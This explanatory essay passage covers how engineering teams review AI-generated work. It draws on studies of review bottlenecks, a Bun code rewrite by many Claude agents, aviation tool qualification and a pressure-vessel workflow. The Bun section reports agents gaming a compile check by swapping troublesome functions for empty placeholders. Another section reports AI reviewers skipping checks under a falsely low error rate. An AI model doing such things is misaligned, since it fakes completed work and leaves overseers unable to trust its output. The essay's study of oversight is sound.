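Participants also had little to lose. Bansal and colleagues paid 5 cents for each right answer about a beer review, with a bonus for high scores. If overreliance depends on what people stand to gain or lose by checking, as Vasconcelos and colleagues argue, an engineer who could lose her licence should check more carefully than these participants did, though deadlines and other work could lead her to check less. In the earlier version of their paper, Buçinca and colleagues expect their findings to apply to experts too, citing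 research in which experts used AI advice much as online participants did. That is plausible for fast judgements about a single case, but less so for work in which the expert's main contribution is a fact that nobody asked about.

In a stronger test, researchers would give engineers different versions of the same tool for several months and plant known defects in some of the work. They would count how many of these defects remained when the work was accepted and measure how long checking took. They would also have to catch any remaining planted defects before anyone relied on the work. Such a test would cost far more than paying an online participant for 15 minutes.

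## How should engineering teams divide and check work done with AI?

When everyone in a firm has an AI agent, the agents can produce more work than people have time to check, so someone has to decide which parts people will read.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before someone merges it into the main version of the program.

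### When production outruns review

The company reached the goal after ten months. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, 2.09 times the monthly average of 21.2 in early 2025. AI probably didn't cause the whole increase. After allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month, the researchers estimated that AI had multiplied output by about 1.46, and two other methods gave smaller effects. Developers chose when to start using AI, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

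Human review did not keep pace.

| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pull requests (early 2025 = 100) | 100 | 310 |
| People reviewing (early 2025 = 100) | 100 | 150 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a reviewer's written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI system reviewed | 19% | 84% |
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |

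The percentages understate how much more code was merged without human review. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were about 310 by the end, and the number with no human review rose from about 11 to roughly 99, a ninefold increase. This happened even though each reviewer was handling twice as many pull requests as before. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, and most of the extra reviews were approvals without comment. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines.

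The other figures don't establish that quality held up. The merge rate and the share of pull requests that reverted (undid) an earlier change both fell only slightly. He and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they acknowledge that it can't rule out hidden defects or code that is harder to maintain. The merge rate measures what reviewers let through, so it reveals little about the code once reviewers have become more lenient, and a revert only happens if someone notices a fault.

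Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. The researchers could not tell whether developers were fixing old bugs or new ones that AI had introduced.

### From code to finished software

A merged change is not yet a finished product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracks the effect of AI tools from lines of code to releases, the numbered versions that developers publish. It compares more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, with similar developers from a year earlier. For agents that work alongside the developer, the estimated increases were as follows:

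| Output per developer | Increase |
| --- | --- |
| Lines of code changed | 741% |
| Files changed | 187% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 109% |
| Pull requests | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 26% |
| Releases | 20% |

Across all the tools studied, including autocomplete and agents that work unattended, commits rose by 180 per cent and releases by about 30 per cent.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the steps people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. Suppose a release takes ten hours of work, six for writing code and four for everything else. If an agent writes the code instantly, each release still takes four hours, so the team can produce at most 2.5 times as many. The agent can raise that limit only by shortening the other steps too.

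The human bottleneck is a plausible explanation for the pattern, but not the only one. A team that releases a new version every month may keep to that schedule and put more into each version, so counting releases would miss part of the gain. The economists estimated how strongly people limit output by fitting a simplified model to the results for autocomplete, and they call the estimate suggestive. Their data also leave out most software that companies write for their own use. In four app marketplaces, however, they found more new apps overall but no increase in total use during the first three months after launch.

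### How to spend ten hours of review

Suppose a team's agents produce 40 changes a day and a careful review takes 30 minutes. Reviewing everything carefully would take 20 hours, but the team has only 10. It could give every change 15 minutes. Or it could carefully review the 4 most consequential changes and 16 of the other 36, leaving 20 unreviewed.

To compare these plans, suppose that 5 per cent of changes have a defect. A missed defect costs 100,000 dollars in a consequential change and 2,000 dollars in any other. A careful review catches 60 per cent of defects, a 15-minute review 40 per cent, and a 13-minute review 35 per cent. These figures are invented, and the table leaves out the cost of repairs.

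| Plan | Defects caught in 100 days, out of 200 | Expected loss per day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No review | 0 | $23,600 |
| 15 minutes for each change | 80 | $14,160 |
| 30 minutes for the 4 consequential changes and 16 others | 60 | $10,640 |
| 30 minutes for the 4, and 13 minutes for each of the other 36 | 75 | $10,340 |
| The same, but the 13-minute reviews catch only 10% of defects | 30 | $11,240 |

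Quickly reviewing every change catches more defects than carefully reviewing half of them, but it loses more money because it misses more of the expensive defects. The cheapest plan is to review the 4 carefully and the rest quickly, but only if the quick reviews remain useful. At the company that He and colleagues studied, much of the extra review consisted of silent approvals. If the team's quick reviews became just as cursory, it would be better to leave 20 changes unreviewed, and everyone would know that nobody had read them.

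Most of the benefit comes from picking the right 4 changes. If the team mistakes one of them for a routine change and leaves it unreviewed, the expected loss rises by about $3,000 a day, nearly the whole advantage over 15-minute reviews. The size of a change is a poor guide to its importance, since a one-line change to the allowable stress matters more than a thousand lines that rearrange a screen. Someone who knows what people will use the software for should choose the 4 changes, without relying solely on an agent's description of a change as "minor".

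With these figures, the 20 unreviewed changes contain one defect a day on average. Something else has to protect the people who use the software:

- Automatic tests that someone wrote from the requirements run on every change.
- Routine changes cannot touch safety calculations or the only copy of any data.
- A few users receive each new version before everyone else.
- The team can quickly restore the previous version.

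The team should also choose the 16 other changes at random, because reviewers might otherwise take the short ones. In 20 working days it would review 320 changes and find about 10 defects, which gives it a rough idea of how many defects are in the 400 that nobody read. A team without these protections should have its agents produce fewer changes, since a change waiting in a queue doesn't harm users.

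### When a team can stop reviewing

A team may want to stop reviewing a kind of task that its agent nearly always gets right. This is dangerous if the team is wrong about the error rate, as an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026) illustrates. The reviewers, apparently AI models, checked drafts of which 30 per cent were wrong. When they had the true rate, they looked up at least one figure in all 40 reviews, and no wrong figure reached the client. When they were told the rate was 3 per cent, they looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5 per cent of cases.

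The false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but lost 0.225 × 600 = 135 minutes to errors, since the experiment counted each error as 600 minutes. Every review that looked up a line exposing the wrong figure corrected it, so the loss came entirely from failing to look up those lines. People might respond less sharply than models to a number in their instructions, but a team that takes an agent's advertised accuracy on trust could lose time in the same way.

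*Counting the Bandages* recommends a minimum amount of evidence before anyone claims that a task needs no review. If q is the highest error rate at which skipping review is acceptable, the team needs about 3/q audits of that kind of task without a single error. The 3 comes from probability. If the true error rate were q, the chance of n clean audits in a row would be

(1 − q)ⁿ ≈ e^(−qn)

and this falls to about 5 per cent when n = 3/q. So a team that sees such a run has good reason to believe that the rate is below q.

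In the earlier checking rule, the engineer's hand calculation cost 200 dollars, caught 40 per cent of defects and saved 19,500 dollars for each defect caught. It stops being worthwhile when the defect rate falls below 200 ÷ (0.4 × 19,500), or about 2.6 per cent. Before she stopped checking, she would need about 117 clean audits if the audits found every defect, or about 293 if they too found only 40 per cent. At 20 programs a year, those audits would take almost 6 years or almost 15 years respectively, and the agent would change many times in that period. A large firm could pool the results of many engineers, but only for similar tasks and the same version of the agent.

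### Independent evidence

A second check adds little if it tends to miss the same defects as the first. Suppose two checks each miss 40 per cent of defects. If their misses are independent, only 16 per cent of defects get past both. If they miss exactly the same defects, 40 per cent get past both, and the second check makes the team more confident without catching any more defects.

The agent's tests missed the error in the vessel program because the agent wrote both from the same reading of the request. It is better for someone who hasn't seen the code to write tests from the requirements. For the 8 mm tank in acid service, such a test would check that the program requires at least 10.1 mm, and the faulty program would fail it.

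But the person who writes the test has to know about the acid. Even a programmer working independently of the agent would write a test that expects 7.1 mm if both had only the engineer's original, incomplete message.

| Evidence | Slip in the code | Missing corrosion allowance | Wall thinner than the records show |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent's own tests | Finds some | Misses it | Misses it |
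| Second program from the same brief | Finds many | Misses it | Misses it |
| Tests by someone who knows the plant | Finds many | Probably finds it | Misses it |
| Hand calculation for a sample of vessels | Finds it if it affects the sample | Finds it if the sample includes acid service and the engineer thinks of corrosion | Misses it |
| Detailed computer simulation of stresses | May expose a wrong thickness | Misses it unless someone enters the thinned wall | Misses it |
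| Measuring the walls | Misses it | May reveal corrosion that prompts the question | Finds it |

Simulation can show high stresses around a pipe connection, where the thin-wall formula is too simple. Physical measurement is the only check in the table that doesn't depend on the records being right, so the engineer should order some measurements even if all the calculations agree.

Staged release means using the program on a small scale first, for example on one unit of the plant while inspectors continue with their old method. If the program stops working or its results differ from the inspectors', the damage is small. But the trial has to last long enough for a fault to show. Acid may take years to eat through a wall, so engineers would learn almost nothing about the allowance from a month without leaks. They would learn much more by comparing the program's list with the inspectors', provided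 that the inspectors' method accounts for corrosion.

### What an existing test suite can carry

The Bun project shows how much work a team can delegate to AI when it already has good tests. Bun runs and packages software written in JavaScript. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), its creator, Sumner, describes converting 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust. He supervised up to 64 copies of Claude at a time and merged the result after 11 days. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

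Nobody could have read the million new lines carefully in that time, so Sumner relied heavily on Bun's existing test suite. The tests were written in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, so they could run against both versions. On one Linux system, the suite's 60,624 tests made nearly 1.4 million comparisons. The agents had to get every test to pass on six platforms, and Sumner checked himself that the tests were running and none had been skipped.

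That last precaution mattered because agents can satisfy a weaker check without doing the work. When he asked them to get the code to compile (turn into a program the computer can run), some replaced troublesome functions with empty placeholders. He changed the instructions and had reviewers reject such workarounds. At least two other copies of Claude reviewed each piece of code. They saw the change but not the reasoning of the agent that wrote it, and were told to assume the change was wrong. There is some support for keeping the author's account from reviewers. *Counting the Bandages* cites research in which removing misleading descriptions restored AI reviewers' ability to find faults in code, while warning them about the descriptions did not.

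Even so, the conversion introduced 19 known regressions, or faults in things that used to work. In one, a line of code both checked a result and updated some data. Rust drops that kind of check from the version users receive, so the update happened only in the developers' version. In another, an agent left in a temporary value that cut the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some users' projects exceeded the new limit.

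The tests missed these faults because they did not cover the conditions in which the faults appeared. They also could not show whether Bun's old behaviour was right, since they were used to check that the new version preserved it. After the merge, the team ran 11 rounds of AI security review and fed random input to the parts of Bun that read files. It also offered the new version to volunteers before the official release. Prisma, a company that tried the new version on its own service, reported that it behaved better than the old one under the conditions that mattered to Prisma, but that the translated code still needed review.

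This account comes from an Anthropic employee describing an Anthropic model, and the 19 regressions are only those found by July 2026. The central claim is still believable because anyone can run Bun and its tests, but the result doesn't transfer easily to other jobs. Bun's agents could answer almost every question about what the new program should do by checking the old one, and they had tests that had accumulated over years. The engineer has no old vessel program and no tests, so she has to write down the requirements.

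### When a tool replaces a check

Aviation has a formal rule for when engineers may rely on a tool without checking its output. DO-178C is the main guidance on aircraft software, and its companion DO-330 covers the tools engineers use to write and verify that software. In *AC 20-115D* (2017), the US Federal Aviation Administration tells applicants to meet the objectives of DO-178C and, where they apply, those of DO-330.

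FAS, a forum on aeronautical software, explains that a tool needs qualification when engineers use it to eliminate, reduce or automate a required process "without its output being verified". Qualification means showing that the tool is dependable enough for that use on a particular aircraft system. The amount of evidence needed depends on what an error in the tool could do. Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools, describes five levels of qualification, the strictest of which approaches the rigour required for the most critical aircraft software.

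Whether an AI assistant needs qualification therefore depends on how engineers use it.

| Use of the assistant | Does anyone verify the output? | Does it need qualification? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It writes code that goes through every normal review and test | Yes | No |
| It reviews code in place of a person | No | Yes |
| It writes tests, and an engineer checks them against the requirements | Yes | No |
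| It summarises test results, and engineers read only the summary | No | Yes |

This rule is useful outside aviation too, because it directs attention to the check that someone has stopped doing. Under it, the company that moved much of its code review to AI would have had to qualify the AI reviewer, but not the agents that wrote the code, as long as people verified the agents' work.

AI assistants are poorly suited to qualification. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a tool that uses mathematical methods to find software errors, lists what DO-330 requires: a document defining what the tool should do and where its coverage ends, a plan for verifying it, a process for handling faults, and controls to ensure that engineers use the qualified version. An assistant that accepts almost any request has no clear limit to its coverage, and its developer may replace the model every few months. *Fifty Years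 of Specification Completeness* (2026) explains that, under DO-330, how much requalification a changed tool needs depends on an analysis of the change. That analysis is manageable for a tool with a list of changed functions, but nobody can list everything that a newly trained model does differently.

In slides from a June 2026 workshop, ELISA (2026), a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, raises the objection that AI output is probabilistic. Engineers can often reduce this variation by fixing a model's version and settings, so that the same question nearly always gets the same answer. But a small change in wording can still produce a different answer, so success on a thousand tested requests doesn't guarantee much about the next one. ELISA concludes that a person has to stay in the loop until the standards change. It lists two pieces of upcoming guidance, a draft international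 standard with an appendix on qualifying AI tools and an aviation document on AI planned for the end of 2026.

Keeping a person in the loop satisfies the rule only if that person verifies the output. The experiments on silent defects suggest that even a careful reviewer may miss more than half of them. A firm could appear to comply by having someone approve the assistant's work, yet be less safe than if it used a well-tested automatic check.

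For many jobs, a simpler way to avoid the problem is to have the agent write a program. If the engineer asks an agent to judge every vessel afresh each year, she has to trust it each time. If it writes a program instead, the firm can test that program thoroughly and keep it unchanged. Even if the agent is unpredictable, the program will give the same thickness for the same inputs, including after the agent has been replaced.

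### Experiments with design teams

Most engineering design is harder to test than software. There is also less evidence on design teams, and it is older. In *A Cautionary Tale About the Impact of AI on Human Design Teams*, Zhang, Raina and colleagues (2021) gave some teams an AI system to help with an engineering design and abruptly changed the problem partway through. The AI improved the initial performance of weak teams but hurt strong teams throughout.

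The average across teams does not show this. A team should probably compare its work with and without an assistant before making the assistant part of its routine, especially if it was already doing well. But the AI system predates today's language models, and a modern agent that can discuss a design and revise it might have a different effect.

In *Human Confidence in Artificial Intelligence and in Themselves*, Chong, Zhang and colleagues (2022) studied why people accept an AI system's suggestions. Participants' confidence in themselves affected their decisions more than their confidence in the AI did. They often blamed themselves when the AI was at fault, which could lead them to rely even more on a poorly performing AI.

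A record of the agent's errors may not be enough to correct the engineer's reliance on it. Suppose she accepts a wrong thickness from the agent and concludes that she is out of practice. She may then defer to the agent more often, even though it made the mistake. A useful record has to show who was wrong, including the cases where she was right but let the agent overrule her.

### A workflow for the pressure-vessel program

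Here is one way a firm could organise the vessel program with an engineer in responsible charge, a second engineer, a programmer and the plant's inspectors.

| Stage | Who does it | What they produce |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specify | Engineer, with an inspector who knows the plant | Units, design code, contents of each tank, corrosion allowances and a definition of failure |
| Prepare tests | Second engineer | Hand-calculated answers for ten vessels, including three in acid service, which the agent does not see |
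| Plan | Agent | Formula, inputs, assumptions and open questions, for the engineer to approve |
| Build | Agent | Program, its own tests, the inputs behind each thickness and a list of what it left untested |
| Check the code | Programmer | Results on the ten hidden vessels, and a review of the parts that calculate thickness |
| Check the results | Second engineer | Recalculations of the narrowest margins and a random sample, done before seeing the program's answers |
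| Check the steel | Inspectors | Wall measurements for the tanks with the narrowest margins |
| Try it out | Engineer and inspectors | Explanations for every difference between the program's list and the existing inspection list |
| Accept | Engineer | A signed decision that says which vessels and uses it covers |

Having the inspector contribute to the specification is probably the easiest way to guard against the missing allowance. He might mention the acid in a five-minute conversation, whereas everyone who works from an incomplete specification could repeat the omission. The second engineer should talk to him separately, because if she copies the allowances from the specification, her tests will repeat any mistakes in them.

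If the agent's program fails a hidden test, the team should tell the agent which requirement the program broke, then test the repaired program on different vessels. Otherwise the agent could fix only the case that failed and leave the rest wrong. If the program is later changed or put to a new use, such as vessels made of another steel, the team should repeat the checks that this could affect.

The full workflow is too much work for a one-off calculation for a low-pressure water tank. There, the engineer could specify the job, look at the plan and recompute the answer herself. The full workflow makes sense when people will rely on the program for hundreds of vessels and a missed defect could injure someone.

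For every result someone checks, the firm should record the type of vessel, the program version, how confident the engineer was beforehand, what the check found and how long it took. It should also record her overrides and any errors that turn up after acceptance. Suppose the records for a year look like this.

| Type of vessel | Results checked | Program wrong | Hours spent checking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
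| Water service | 200 | 1 | 50 |
| Acid service | 100 | 12 | 25 |

The program was wrong on about 4 per cent of the vessels, and the engineer might have guessed that figure correctly. But she spent 15 minutes on every vessel, although errors were 24 times as common in acid service. Her trust was right on average, but too high for the acid tanks and too low for the others. She should move some of her time to the acid tanks and find out why the program fails there.

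These records include only the errors that somebody found. To estimate how many errors remain, two engineers can sometimes check the same vessels separately. Suppose one finds 6 errors and the other finds 5, with 3 in common. The first engineer found 3 of the 5 errors her colleague found, which suggests she finds about 60 per cent of all errors. If so, there are about 6 ÷ 0.6 = 10 errors. Together they found 8, so about 2 remain. The estimate will be too low if both tend to overlook the same kind of error, such as a missing allowance.

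The overrides can also show that she trusts the program too little for some vessels. If she rejected 15 of its results and later measurements or recalculations showed that 9 of them were right, she could look at what those 9 had in common before deciding where to check less.
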